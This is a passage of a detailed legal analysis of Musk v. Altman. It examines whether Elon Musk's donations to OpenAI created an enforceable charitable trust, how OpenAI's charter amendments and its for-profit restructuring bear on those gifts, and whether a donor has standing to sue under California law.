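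The Delaware statute does not mention property that a corporation received before an amendment, and the court in *Oberly* did not decide how an amendment affects such property. Because the court applied corporate law, OpenAI could argue that a valid amendment changes the purposes for everything it owns. A critic could answer with the directors' special duty and with Article Five, which makes the dedication irrevocable. OpenAI would then say that the property is dedicated to whatever purposes Article Three states at the time. Both readings are possible, but the word "irrevocably" favors the critic, since a dedication means much less if the people it restrains can change its purposes.

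Which state's law applies is also in dispute. Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, such as meetings and bylaws. The petitioners accepted this but argued that California law governed OpenAI's charitable assets, because OpenAI was headquartered and had built up those assets there. OpenAI declined to debate the choice of law while it was negotiating with both Attorneys General.

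The petitioners argued that OpenAI could not use donations from before April 2020, or products it had developed with them, for the new mission. They cited *Pacific Home*, although *Holt* and *Queen of Angels* support the point better. They also suspected that OpenAI had changed its mission for Microsoft's benefit. Their evidence was largely the timing, and they conceded that there were serious arguments against open-source AI. OpenAI replied that the charitable assets were now mainly the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit company, and that nobody had diverted that stake to private use. It did not directly answer the argument about the amendment.

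Even if the petitioners were right, the effect might be smaller than they hoped. Nearly all of Musk's donations came before the amendment, but OpenAI spent the money long ago. The remaining asset is what the nonprofit received for the technology it transferred in 2019, which is now part of its shareholding. If a court traced the old assets into those shares, the nonprofit would have to use part of them for the 2015 purposes of AI research, development and distribution, and seek to open source technology "when applicable". That might rule out spending that part on ordinary health care, but it would not clearly force OpenAI to publish any models.

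### Who can enforce the certificate

These rules govern what a charity must do with its property, and separate rules determine who can sue it. In Delaware, the Attorney General represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom Delaware News (2025) identifies in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity". The *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) recites California law giving that state's Attorney General primary responsibility for making charities comply with their articles of incorporation. Directors and members, unlike donors, have duties or votes in the corporation, so they can often sue too.

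In *Derblom v. Archdiocese of Hartford* (2023), the Connecticut Supreme Court held that the executor of an estate had no standing to sue over a large bequest to a Catholic school after the archdiocese closed the school. The will had left the money for the school's general purposes. The court reasoned that such a gift does not create a trust that the donor can enforce, and that the Attorney General is the proper person to protect it. The decision does not bind California courts, but OpenAI cited it, along with *Pacific Home* and *Oberly*, in arguing that Musk could not sue as a settlor.

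Musk could draw the opposite conclusion from *Pacific Home* and argue that if accepting a gift binds the charity as firmly as a donor's written terms would, the donor should be able to enforce that obligation. But *Pacific Home* concerned what the charity owed, not who could sue. If every general-purpose gift gave its donor the right to sue, anyone who had given $20 to a hospital could challenge its plans in court.

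Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that because Musk had left OpenAI years earlier, he could sue only if he had an interest in its assets, so she did not rest his standing on the certificate alone. As a donor, Musk had to show that his own gifts came with terms in order to hold OpenAI to its mission, even if those terms matched purposes that already bound OpenAI.

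## When a gift creates a charitable trust

If Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, his terms would have bound OpenAI without a contract, and its board could not have removed them by amendment. He did not need to have used the word "trust". California law requires an intention to create a trust, property for the trustee to hold, and a charitable purpose. Gonzalez Rogers took this test from a 1999 California case about a golf course.

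### The desert preserve in Palm Springs

In June 1986, the trustee of a foundation under Pearl McManus's will gave the city of Palm Springs 30 acres of land. The deed required the city to use the land forever as a preserve for desert plants and animals. If it did not, the land would pass to the Living Desert Reserve, a conservation organization. Less than three years after accepting the gift, the city decided it wanted a golf course there instead. It offered the Reserve $200,000 for its interest, and when the Reserve declined, the city used eminent domain to take that interest.

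The trial judge ruled that the city owed the Reserve nothing. The Court of Appeal reversed and called the city's tactics "unfair and unseemly", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Palm Springs to Pay*. The city eventually paid $1.2 million to settle, according to CP&DR's *Legal FYI* (2001).

Courts cite *City of Palm Springs v. Living Desert Reserve* (1999) for the elements of a charitable trust, although the court found no trust in that case. California's Attorney General had joined the appeal to argue that a gift of land to the city created one. Justice McKinster listed the three elements of a trust but held that the gift was conditional, because the deed expressly provided that the city would forfeit the land to a named third party if it broke the condition.

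The recipient of a conditional gift owns the property outright until it breaks the condition, and the only remedy then is forfeiture. A trustee has a duty to carry out the gift's purpose, so a court can order it to do that. McKinster explained that courts prefer to find a trust because forfeiture is harsh and does little to provide the public benefit the donor wanted.

OpenAI pointed out in its motion for summary judgment that Musk had disclaimed any right to take his donations back. He therefore could not claim a conditional gift that would revert to him, and had to show that OpenAI held the money in trust.

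### Applying the elements to an AI laboratory

The donor's intention must be apparent to other people. A donor's private assumption that a laboratory will publish its models does not create a trust, but the written instruction "use this money only for models whose weights you publish" probably does. "I hope you will keep publishing" usually expresses a wish, which imposes no duty.

The donor also has to express the intention by the time of the gift, because a donor cannot add terms to money already given. This limits the value of Musk's best evidence. He demanded "a firm commitment" to the nonprofit in September 2017, but OpenAI says he had stopped his large quarterly gifts that August. The demand could attach terms only to what he paid afterwards, roughly $10 million in rent. For his earlier gifts, he needed terms from 2015, 2016 or early 2017.

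Money, shares and equipment can be trust property, but advice cannot. Musk said he had also contributed his time, expertise, reputation and contacts. OpenAI answered that a trustee cannot hold another person's skill or labor, which seems right. Musk also gave OpenAI some Tesla cars and named four employees who should have them. Those four received the cars, so even if the gift was restricted, OpenAI did what he asked. Computing credits, a common gift to AI laboratories, are a harder case because the right to use another company's machines can be property, but nothing is left of it after the laboratory has trained its model.

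The charitable purpose is usually the easiest element for an AI laboratory to meet. Section 28 of the Third Restatement of Trusts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute that courts may follow but do not have to, covers the advancement of knowledge and other purposes that benefit the community. Open research on AI would qualify, but a gift to improve one company's products would not. The dispute over Musk's gifts was about whether he gave them for a purpose specific enough to create a trust, and whether he had told anyone about that purpose. Nobody seriously disputed that the gifts were charitable.

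### The March 2025 ruling

Gonzalez Rogers first considered these questions when Musk asked for a preliminary injunction in November 2024. He wanted her to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit or transferring any material assets, including intellectual property, until the case ended. In a later filing on remedies, OpenAI (2026) recounted his argument that the California and Delaware Attorneys General had not approved the plan and might never do so.

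A plaintiff who wants a preliminary injunction must normally show that he is likely to win, that he will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors him, and that the order would serve the public interest. In the federal courts of the western states, a strong showing on one of these requirements can partly make up for a weaker showing on another. A plaintiff there who raises only "serious questions" about the merits can still get an injunction if the balance of hardship strongly favors him and he meets the other requirements.

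OpenAI argued that nothing showed it had solicited Musk's donations subject to the commitments he described. The judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, calling the founders' emails "highly suggestive". The emails discussed OpenAI's altruistic aims, and Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about those aims when he seemed upset.

In April 2016, while he was making quarterly gifts to OpenAI, Musk wrote in an email that the power of AI should be "not controlled by any one company or person", and that the founders had created OpenAI for this reason. This is one of the better emails for his case because it clearly states a purpose. But it explains why OpenAI existed without specifying what OpenAI could do with his money.

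She weighed this against evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. A donor who believed he had placed his money in trust for a permanent nonprofit would be unlikely to propose that. But Musk's plans in 2017 are weak evidence of what he told the others in 2015 or 2016. With no gift document to settle the matter, she called his chance of success a toss-up, which was not enough for an injunction.

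She also explained what would follow if a trust existed, and most of it favored Musk:

- **Public interest.** Preventing or remedying a breach would serve the public. She accepted that if a transfer to a for-profit put the purposes in the certificate at risk, the public would benefit from an injunction.
- **Balance of hardship.** This "would certainly tip towards plaintiffs". Altman and Brockman had disclaimed any intention of using OpenAI to enrich themselves, so she saw nothing unfair in keeping its structure as it was until a prompt trial.
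- **Irreparable harm.** She agreed that such harm occurs when "the public's money" pays for a nonprofit's conversion, referring to the tax deductions that donors receive. But she noted that Musk's own offer in February 2025 to buy OpenAI's assets for $97.4 billion, with other investors, undermined his claim of harm.

Each of these findings assumed that a trust existed, so they could not make up for the doubt about whether it did. The judge denied the injunction and offered Musk an early trial.

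Lawyers and commentators disagreed about what the ruling meant. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School thought the judge had concluded that there "might well be a charitable trust", according to NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). That is fair if "might well" means about even odds. Others thought the judge doubted whether Musk had the right to sue. *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that she had accepted his standing in a footnote, and that the toss-up was whether a trust existed. The text of the ruling supports this reading. An Attorney General, who clearly can sue, would have faced the same doubt about whether Musk's gifts created a trust.

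Meyer (2025), in *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail*, quotes Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School as saying that a donor without a binding contract cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. Tewari asked whether Altman's reply to Musk in September 2017 was a real promise or an illusory one. That is the right question for a contract claim, but the donor's words matter more for a trust claim, because the donor, as settlor, creates the trust and the recipient accepts its terms by taking the money. Altman's vague reply therefore damages a trust claim less than a contract claim, provided that Musk had stated a term clearly before he paid.

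### General purposes and specific purposes

OpenAI's main argument against a trust rested on comment a of the official commentary to section 28. Under that comment, a gift to support a charitable institution's work in general is charitable but "does not create a trust as that term is used in ...". A gift to the same institution for a specific purpose, "such as to support medical research", does create one. A university therefore holds a gift for cancer research as trustee but owns an unrestricted gift outright.

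The words "as that term is used in this Restatement" are important because California judges also use "trust" more broadly. *Pacific Home* treated everything a charitable corporation owns as subject to a trust for its stated purposes. In another 1953 decision of the California Supreme Court, Justice Traynor upheld an order that transferred all the property of the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society to a new trustee. The trial court had found that the society held its property for charitable purposes and had repudiated its trust. In this broad sense, OpenAI has held all its assets in trust since 2015, regardless of what Musk said to anyone. The Restatement's narrower sense covers only gifts with a specific purpose, and Musk needed a trust of this kind because it would make him a settlor.

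The American Law Institute's later Restatement of Charitable Nonprofit Organizations (2021) treats gifts differently. It covers charities organized as corporations or as trusts, and it distinguishes restricted assets from unrestricted ones. A charity must honor a restriction whatever its legal form, so whether the gift technically created a trust matters less.

This approach is simpler, but it would not obviously have helped Musk. A term that only repeats the charity's purposes does not further restrict how the charity can use the gift on the day it is made. He would have had to argue that such a term becomes a restriction when the charity changes its purposes.

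### Can a donor's condition repeat the mission?

Musk testified that he gave on two terms, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source. OpenAI replied that these were its own public commitments, to which all its donors gave. Its argument has these steps:

1. A gift to a charity creates a trust only if the donor gives it for a specific purpose.
2. The only terms Musk could identify were that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source.
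3. Those terms repeat what OpenAI had already told the public in its certificate, the OpenAI Charter and similar documents.
4. Every donor gives on the understanding that a charity will pursue its stated mission.
5. If terms that match the mission were enough, every donor to every charity would be a settlor, and no gift would be a general-purpose gift.

OpenAI did not state the last step in those words, but its argument depends on it. The conclusion would be absurd, because comment a expressly recognizes general-purpose gifts.

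Step 1 follows the Restatement. Musk argued that comment a applies only to members of the public, not to a charity's founders. In the ruling on FindLaw, the judge called this argument "novel, and unsupported" and did not decide it. A founder's gift differs from a stranger's because the founder may have helped choose the mission. But a founder can also write stronger protections into the certificate, so there is less reason to give him special treatment afterwards.

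For step 2, OpenAI relied on its tax filings and audited accounts, which reported no gifts with donor restrictions. Musk had access to them and did not object. But under the tax form's instructions, a donor restriction limits a gift to a use more specific than the purposes in the charity's own articles. A condition that matched the mission would not count, so its absence from the form does little to prove that Musk never set one. The filings are better evidence that he had not imposed anything stricter than the mission.

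Step 3 is doubtful because OpenAI's heavily qualified certificate was looser than the terms Musk described. An unqualified duty to publish, or a ban on moving the laboratory into a company with investors, would have gone well beyond the certificate. The closer Musk's terms were to the public mission, the easier they are to prove, but the less they distinguish him from other donors. He has little in writing to show that he stated stricter terms.

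Step 4 is true, but step 5 does not follow from it. Expecting a charity to keep its commitments is different from making them a term of a gift. Suppose an animal shelter has a policy of never killing a healthy animal. One donor likes the policy and sends $100. Another sends $1 million with a letter that reads, "You may use this only while you keep your no-kill policy." Both want the shelter to keep the policy, but only the second has told it that its use of the money depends on doing so. That term remains even if the board later drops the policy. Most donors never write such a letter, so accepting that this one creates a trust would not make every donor a settlor.

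Gonzalez Rogers reached a similar result in January 2026. She found no case law requiring a settlor to add conditions beyond a charity's existing mission. She reasoned that a gift to a hospital or university for medical research creates a trust even though the institution already does such research. She thought the same was true of a gift made on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit, open-source organization. Whether Musk had attached that condition was disputed, and she left the question for trial.

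Her conclusion is defensible, but the example does not fully support it. A research university also teaches students and builds dormitories, so a gift for medical research covers only part of its mission and cannot pay for a dormitory. Musk's two terms applied to all of OpenAI's activities. A better comparison would be a gift "for medical research" to an institute that does nothing else, but comment a does not cover that case.

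The judge also cited a passage in the commentary under which a trust can be charitable without naming a specific purpose, but that passage fits a different situation, such as a donor giving a bank $1 million "for charitable purposes". The bank must be a trustee, because it is not a charity and cannot keep the money. A charity that receives an unrestricted gift is already bound by its own purposes, so there is no need to treat the gift as a separate trust.

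Musk's condition that OpenAI "remain a nonprofit" also fits poorly into a trust, because it describes how an organization must be set up, whereas a trust imposes duties about property. He could have restated the condition as a duty to use his gifts, and whatever they produced, only for nonprofit research. That would be a proper trust purpose, but it would leave OpenAI free to run a business with other people's money.

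General-purpose gifts remain a separate category after the January ruling, including gifts from donors who say nothing and from donors who write "for general purposes". To identify them, OpenAI compared the content of the donor's term with the charity's mission, while the judge asked whether the donor had attached a term at all. Her test fits trust law better because trusts depend on the settlor's intention.

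The January ruling also creates a risk for charities. As evidence of the two terms, the judge cited a deposition that Musk gave years after his donations. If later testimony were enough to prove a term, a charity could not know, when spending a gift, whether it held that gift in trust. Courts could reduce this risk by requiring that the donor state the terms to the charity before it accepts the gift. The ruling does not require this, perhaps because the judge had only to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial.

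Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge and jurors were supposed to consider whether the founders' communications had established a trust, but the trial did not resolve that question. The jurors needed to answer only two of the eight questions on their form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), and their answers to those two ended the case because Musk had sued too late.

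### What remains after the charity spends the money

A charitable trust needs property, even when its terms are clear, and OpenAI had spent Musk's cash long before he sued. OpenAI's lawyers stressed this at trial and also argued that his gifts were not specific enough, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

A trustee who has spent trust money must normally still make good the loss if the spending fell outside the trust's purpose. But OpenAI used donations to pay for an AI laboratory that published much of its early research, which is largely what Musk said he wanted. His better argument therefore concerns what the money produced and what OpenAI later did with those results.

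Courts can follow trust property into whatever the trustee exchanged it for, which lawyers call tracing. Suppose a charity holds $1 million in trust for open research and buys a building with it. If it later sells the building for $3 million, it holds the $3 million on the same trust. If the trust money paid for only a quarter of the building, the trust's share of the sale price is $750,000. Money spent on rent leaves nothing to trace once the charity has used the office for the month. Of Musk's $38 million, $12.7 million went on rent.

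Salaries are harder to classify because they pay for work that, at an AI laboratory, produces code, trained models and patents. There is a good argument that the results of this work should stay in the trust. If a donor funds medical research that produces a new drug, the trustee should not be free to treat the patent as its own just because it has spent the original cash, since the trust would then end as soon as the research succeeded.

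The opposing argument is that assigning part of an AI model to one person's gifts involves a lot of guesswork, especially if the charity kept no separate accounts. The model also depends on its developers' skill, earlier published research, donated or discounted computing, and money from many other donors. No court decided how these arguments applied to OpenAI. A trust over intellectual property seems most plausible when a gift paid for an identifiable project, but Musk's gifts supported the laboratory as a whole.

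If a court accepted the argument, it could trace the intellectual property through the 2019 transfer into the nonprofit's shares in the for-profit. Excluding the rent, Musk gave about $25 million, or 19% of the $133.2 million that OpenAI received in donations from 2016 to 2020. As a rough estimate, the same proportion of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake in October 2025 would be about $25 billion. The true figure would probably be much lower, because this method credits early donations with value that later investment and research created. Whatever the amount, it would remain dedicated to charity and would not go to Musk.

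OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly pointed to the nonprofit's stake, which they valued at roughly $200 billion by the time of the trial. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared this defense to a bank robber who takes $1 million and points out that he left $100 million behind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. The comparison assumes that OpenAI took something from the charity, but if the nonprofit received a fair price for its technology, it exchanged one asset for another.

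Even a sale at a fair price can breach a trust if it defeats the trust's purpose. If a donor gives a museum a painting on trust to keep it on public display, a good price would not justify selling it to a private collector. If Musk had created a trust for open research, selling the research to a closed company might have breached the trust at any price. If the trust was only to advance AI for public benefit, a sale that paid for more such work could be proper.

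### Five gifts of $1 million

The two sides' arguments are easier to compare on simpler facts than those of Musk's case. Suppose five people each give $1 million directly to a nonprofit AI laboratory in 2018, and its certificate has the same wording as OpenAI's 2015 certificate. Two years later, the laboratory moves its code to a for-profit company and stops publishing.

| What came with the gift | Result on OpenAI's argument | Result on Musk's argument |
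|---|---|---|
| No note | No trust | No trust, unless the donor is a founder and founders are exempt from comment a |
| A note reading "for general purposes" | No trust | No trust, with the same possible exception |
| A letter asking for open release | No trust, because the letter repeats the mission | A trust, if the letter set a term and did not just express a hope |
| An email exchange about nonprofit status | No trust, because the emails describe the organization and do not restrict the money | Possibly a trust, depending on what the emails show the donor intended |
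| A signed restriction to open-source research | A trust, if the restriction is narrower than the mission | A trust |

The laboratory must use all five gifts for the purposes in its certificate, even the one sent without a note. The donor who sent no note is in a slightly better position to claim a restriction than the one who wrote "for general purposes", because that donor could still offer evidence of an earlier conversation without contradicting anything in writing.

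Whether the letter binds the laboratory depends heavily on its wording. "Please use this for research that you release openly" could be a polite instruction or only a request. It is more likely to be binding if the donor sent it before the money and the laboratory acknowledged it. OpenAI's 2020 certificate replaced "open source" with "distribute", so the same letter would have matched the mission in 2018 but been narrower than the mission in 2021. On OpenAI's reasoning, the donor could create a trust only in 2021, after the laboratory had weakened its own commitment, but a donor should not get less protection because the charity had promised more.

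The email exchange is closest to Musk's case. Suppose the donor writes, "I will give this only if you stay a nonprofit." The laboratory replies that it is enthusiastic about being a nonprofit, and the donor pays the next day. That is better evidence than Musk had, because the donor paid so soon after stating the term. A court could still decide that the donor set a condition for giving but did not limit how the laboratory could use the money. The result is uncertain and would probably require a trial.

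The signed restriction is the safest of the five, but it may not create a trust in the strict sense. In *L.B. Research v. UCLA Foundation*, UCLA had accepted a $1 million gift for a professorship on the donor's conditions. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Donor Standing to Sue to Enforce Terms of Donation* explains that the court held the agreement to be a contract subject to a condition, not a charitable trust. The court let the donor sue. The agreement's gift-over made it resemble the Palm Springs deed. A donor to an AI laboratory who includes a gift-over should therefore also state that the laboratory has a duty to carry out the purpose. Otherwise, a court may conclude that the only remedy is to move the money elsewhere.

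## Whether a donor may sue

Even if Musk's gifts created a charitable trust, he needed standing (the right to sue) to enforce it, and donors traditionally had none. If a library broke its legal duty by spending a gift for children's books on a café, the donor could complain to the Attorney General but could not sue.

One reason is that a donor no longer owns the money, so he personally loses nothing when the charity misuses it. A charitable trust also serves an indefinite group of people, and the Attorney General acts for all of them. Justice Yegan (2007) explained in *Patton v. Sherwood*, a California appeal decision, that the limit also protects trustees from vexatious suits by a large and changing public. Without it, a charity with 10,000 donors could face lawsuits that made opposite demands.

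The rule has always had exceptions. One trustee can sue another, and a private person can sue if they have a special interest, meaning a stake in the trust distinct from the general public's. A resident of a nursing home that a trust supports might have such an interest if the trustees planned to close the home. Musk had to show either that he had a special interest or that the law now let donors sue without one.

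### The settlor in the two Restatements

The American Law Institute has changed its position on whether a donor may sue. Section 391 of the Second Restatement of Trusts (1959) allows suits by the Attorney General, a co-trustee or a person with a special interest. It excludes members of the public without such an interest and "the settlor or his heirs".

Section 94 of the Third Restatement (2012) instead allows a suit "by a settlor, or by another person who has a special interest". The word "another" implies that a settlor has a special interest simply because he created the trust. Under section 391, a settlor needed some other connection to the trust, such as being a trustee. The commentary to section 94 justifies the change by donors' reasonable expectations and the need for better enforcement, and acknowledges that it departs from traditional doctrine.

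Gonzalez Rogers relied on section 94 when she first accepted Musk's standing in March 2025, citing "the modern trend in that direction". But the Institute does not make law, so the change could help Musk only if California had adopted it. Section 94 also covers only trusts, so a donor whose gift was for general purposes cannot rely on it.

### The California cases

In the leading California case, *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, three of the college's trustees sued the other 23 over a plan to teach conventional medicine. The Attorney General argued that only he could bring such a case. Traynor (1964) held that the three trustees could sue as well.

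The Attorney General's conduct helped the trustees' argument. He told the court he had no information on whether the college was diverting its assets, yet he had concluded that the changes would not harm the public. Traynor called this test of public harm "clearly incorrect", because a charity must use its assets for the purposes for which it received them, even if another use would benefit the public. An Attorney General may also never hear about a breach or be too busy to pursue it. Traynor therefore saw no reason to stop "other responsible individuals" from suing on a charity's behalf.

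*Holt* can be cited both for and against letting donors sue. Traynor repeated an older rule that a person who objects must have "some definite interest in the property", as a trustee, a beneficiary or the holder of a reversionary interest (a right to get the property back). But he recognized an "interest of donors" who had given their money for particular charitable purposes. No donor was suing, so the court did not decide whether that interest was enough to sue. Justice McComb, dissenting, thought the legislature had given enforcement to the Attorney General alone and that judges should leave any change to the legislature.

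In the next major case, the donor, the L.B. Research and Education Foundation, sued over a $1 million professorship it had endowed at UCLA in July 2000 for research in heart and chest surgery. The signed agreement required each holder to be a trained cardiac surgeon with a strong research record and entitled the donor to annual accounts. The donor alleged that UCLA had chosen an unqualified person despite objections from the donor and the Attorney General, and had refused to pass the money to the medical school at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), even though the agreement required it.

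In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (Vogel, 2005), UCLA argued that the gift was a charitable trust that only the Attorney General could enforce. The trial judge agreed, but the appeals court reversed, holding mainly that the agreement was a contract subject to a condition, which the donor could enforce as a party. The court added that the donor would have had standing even if the gift had created a trust. Because the case was at an early stage, the court had to resolve ambiguities in the agreement in the donor's favor.

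Two years later, *Patton v. Sherwood* involved a couple who had put minor-league baseball stock valued at $2.4 million into three trusts. Each trust paid income to one of their children, and the remainder would eventually go to charity. The husband, Lowell Patton, accused the trustees of charging excessive fees, but the trial judge ruled that he had no standing to object to the trustees' accounts.

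Yegan reversed because the trust documents had reserved Patton's right to object and to sue for breach of trust. But he also called it "well established" that a settlor "who retains no reversionary interest" cannot sue independently of the Attorney General. The two statements are consistent if a settlor can reserve a right to sue but does not have one automatically. Musk had reserved no such right against OpenAI.

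The decision is more favorable to donors than that general rule suggests. Yegan noted that several older cases against donors predated a 1983 law that defined the beneficiaries of a charitable trust to include "any person entitled to enforce the trust". But that definition does not identify who is entitled, and Yegan needed to decide only that a settlor could reserve in writing the right to enforce the trust.

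In a later case, a dissident group called the Autonomous Region sued the trustee of the trust that holds the literature of Narcotics Anonymous, claiming to be one of the trust's settlors. In *The Autonomous Region of Narcotics Anonymous v. Narcotics Anonymous World Services, Inc* (2022), the California Court of Appeal rejected the claim because the trust document named a single settlor, the worldwide fellowship acting through its delegates, and the group was only one part of that fellowship.

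The group also failed to establish a special interest. The fellowship could revoke the trust at any time and so could supervise the trustee itself. The Bar Association of San Francisco's *Court Protects Narcotics Anonymous Trust from Rebels* explains that this power removes the problem special-interest standing exists to solve. Musk could not revoke his gifts, so this reasoning did not count against him, but the court in the Narcotics Anonymous case did not decide whether the settlor of an irrevocable trust may sue.

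Debra Turner sued her fellow directors of the Conrad Prebys Foundation over a settlement with the founder's disinherited son that cost $15 million, including taxes. Six months later, the other directors declined to re-elect her. In *Turner v. Victoria* (Guerrero, 2023), the California Supreme Court held that she could continue the case because she had been a director when she filed it. Otherwise, directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by voting the plaintiff off the board.

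Musk had no standing under *Turner* because he had left OpenAI's board more than six years before his first lawsuit. If California law applied, he could have continued a suit filed before he resigned in February 2018. But OpenAI did not announce its for-profit subsidiary until 2019, so he would have had little to sue over while he was a director.

### Where the money in *L.B. Research* would have gone

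*L.B. Research* is the only one of these cases in which a donor to an existing charity won, and both sides argued over why. OpenAI told the court that the agreement in that case had provided for a "reversion" if UCLA broke its terms, and that a donor without such a right could not sue. Musk had disclaimed any right to get his money back, so on this reading the case did not help him.

In the January 2026 ruling in *Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers replied that the money would have gone to another University of California medical school and never to the donor. The agreement supports her, since the money was to go to UCSF or, if UCSF closed its program, to another campus. If the whole university dropped the specialty, its president could choose a new purpose after considering the donor's wishes.

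The disagreement comes partly from loose wording. Vogel borrowed a passage from the Palm Springs golf-course case in which property could "revert" either to the donor's estate or to a substitute recipient. Strictly speaking, a transfer to a substitute recipient is a gift-over, not a reversion. If a true reversion had been required, the foundation would have lost its case against UCLA.

OpenAI was therefore wrong about where the money went, but Musk's position still differs from the foundation's. The foundation had a signed contract, a gift-over and a right to annual accounts. The judge wrote that Musk had a "similar advisement interest", but his documented right was to advise the funds that passed on his money. He could recommend OpenAI as a recipient, but that right gave him no say in what OpenAI did next.

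OpenAI had a better argument based on Vogel's statement that the Attorney General's power does not prevent a donor from suing "in this type of case". OpenAI read those words as limiting the statement to donors with written rights like the foundation's. It cited two rulings from the federal court for central California, *Horiike v. Humane Society* (2016) and *Jimirro v. Paley Center for Media* (2025). Both held that *L.B. Research* does not let a donor without a reversionary interest enforce a charitable trust.

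Those rulings are right that the case was mainly about a contract, but the lack of a reversion cannot be the reason to distinguish it, because the foundation had none either. The rulings did not bind Gonzalez Rogers, since one federal trial judge need not follow another, and she did not discuss them.

A further problem is that, in *Musk v. Altman*, she said the appeal court rejected UCLA's argument because a donor can enforce the trust it created. The court actually found a contract, and Vogel wrote that it "would have reversed" on that ground if it had found a trust. Yegan therefore called the passage dicta, meaning remarks that were not needed for the decision and do not bind later courts.

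Musk could answer that Vogel began the opinion by finding that the donor had standing "in either event". When a court gives two independent reasons for a result, both can count as holdings. The argument is reasonable, but the conditional wording makes Yegan's reading more natural. *L.B. Research* is therefore good evidence that a California court might let a settlor sue, but weaker evidence that one has already done so.

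### How secure the ruling on settlors is

Gonzalez Rogers concluded that Musk had standing "both as a settlor and through his special interest". The second ground largely repeats the first, because she based the special interest mainly on his being the settlor. Whether he was a settlor depended on whether he had attached terms to his gifts, which she left for trial. If a jury had found that he gave for general purposes, he would have lost both his standing and his trust claim.

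Her reasoning on the law had these steps:

1. *Holt* made the Second Restatement part of California trust law.
2. California courts now consult the Third Restatement as its updated version.
3. Section 94 of the Third Restatement lets a settlor sue.
4. OpenAI cited no case requiring California to adopt the Third Restatement one provision at a time.

The first step is a problem for Musk because the Second Restatement expressly excludes settlors, so he also needed California to have adopted the reversal. The cases in the second step don't show that it did. *Carne v. Worthington* (2016) says that California courts "may look to" the Third Restatement "for guidance", but a court can consult a source without accepting everything in it. The Narcotics Anonymous decision used the updated section to define a special interest but, as OpenAI pointed out, did not address the new rule for settlors.

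California's Probate Code gives the judge's approach some support. It incorporates the common law of trusts except where a statute changes it. According to the official comment, which the California Court of Appeal quoted, "common law" here means the "contemporary and evolving rules of decision" that courts develop, not the law as it stood on a fixed date. A California court could therefore adopt section 94 without new legislation.

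A federal court has less freedom, because it must follow the state's highest court on state-law claims. OpenAI cited an earlier ruling that federal courts must apply "existing state law without predicting potential changes in that law". If the highest court has not answered a question, a federal judge has to estimate what it would decide, giving weight to the state's appellate decisions. Much therefore depends on whether California had already decided whether a donor may sue.

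There is a good argument that California law already denied settlors standing before *Holt*. Yegan listed *O'Hara v. Grand Lodge*, a 1931 California Supreme Court decision, among the cases holding that a settlor lacks standing, and Traynor quoted it with approval in *Holt*. Gonzalez Rogers discussed neither *O'Hara* nor *Patton*. She wrote that only the Attorney General could enforce a charitable trust before *Holt*, but *O'Hara* had already recognized that trustees, beneficiaries and holders of a reversionary interest could sue. California law had not extended that right to settlors.

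Musk's best response is that *O'Hara* is old and that the California Supreme Court has since moved steadily toward wider enforcement. Traynor's remark about donors supports this, as does the court's willingness in *Turner* to protect a director who had lost her seat. But trustees and directors are few and, unlike donors, have a duty to look after the charity, which is why Traynor thought their suits would not amount to harassment.

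The ruling reasonably predicts where California law may go, but it goes further than any of these California decisions held. OpenAI could raise the point again if Musk appeals his May 2026 defeat, because a winning party may defend a judgment on grounds other than the one the trial court used. The Ninth Circuit would decide this legal question afresh, and it could ask the California Supreme Court to answer it.

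### Section 5142 and a Delaware corporation

California also has a statute on who may sue a charitable corporation. Before the legislature passed section 5142 of the Corporations Code in 1978, the equivalent provisions mentioned only the Attorney General. Guerrero sets out the longer list that replaced them:

| Who may sue for breach of a charitable trust | Musk's position |
|---|---|
| The corporation, or a member suing in its name | He ceased to be a member in February 2018 |
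| An officer | He held no office when he sued |
| A director | He left the board in February 2018 |
| A person with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the trust's assets | Disputed |
| The Attorney General, or a relator | The Attorney General refused to make him a relator (a private person allowed to sue in the state's name) |

The list does not mention donors, settlors or people with a special interest, so Musk had to fit the fourth category, which covers people with a reversionary, property or contractual interest. He had disclaimed a reversion, and OpenAI owned the money. Only a contractual interest remained, but he had dropped his last contract claim in October 2025.

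Gonzalez Rogers nevertheless found that Musk qualified, "given his special interest and arguable quasi-contractual interest". This is probably the weakest part of her ruling on standing. A special interest is a common-law ground that the legislature did not include in the statute's list, and a quasi-contract is a remedy that courts impose when there is no contract. She did not explain why either interest fit the statute's wording.

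OpenAI also argued that section 5142 does not apply to it. Under the Code's definitions, "corporation" in that section means one organized under California's nonprofit law or expressly made subject to the section. OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, and the separate chapter on corporations from other states does not mention section 5142, although other provisions in the same part of the Code do mention such corporations. OpenAI added that no court had applied the section to a corporation from another state.

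OpenAI's other argument relied on the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its members. Without this rule, California might require five directors on a board while Delaware allowed three. OpenAI said a claim that a corporation has exceeded its purposes is a classic internal matter.

In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge answered that the doctrine does not apply when another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the transaction. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where it built up its charitable assets and allegedly broke its duties. She cited *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California court applied California law to a chief executive's claim that a Delaware corporation had forced him out for reporting possible wrongdoing.

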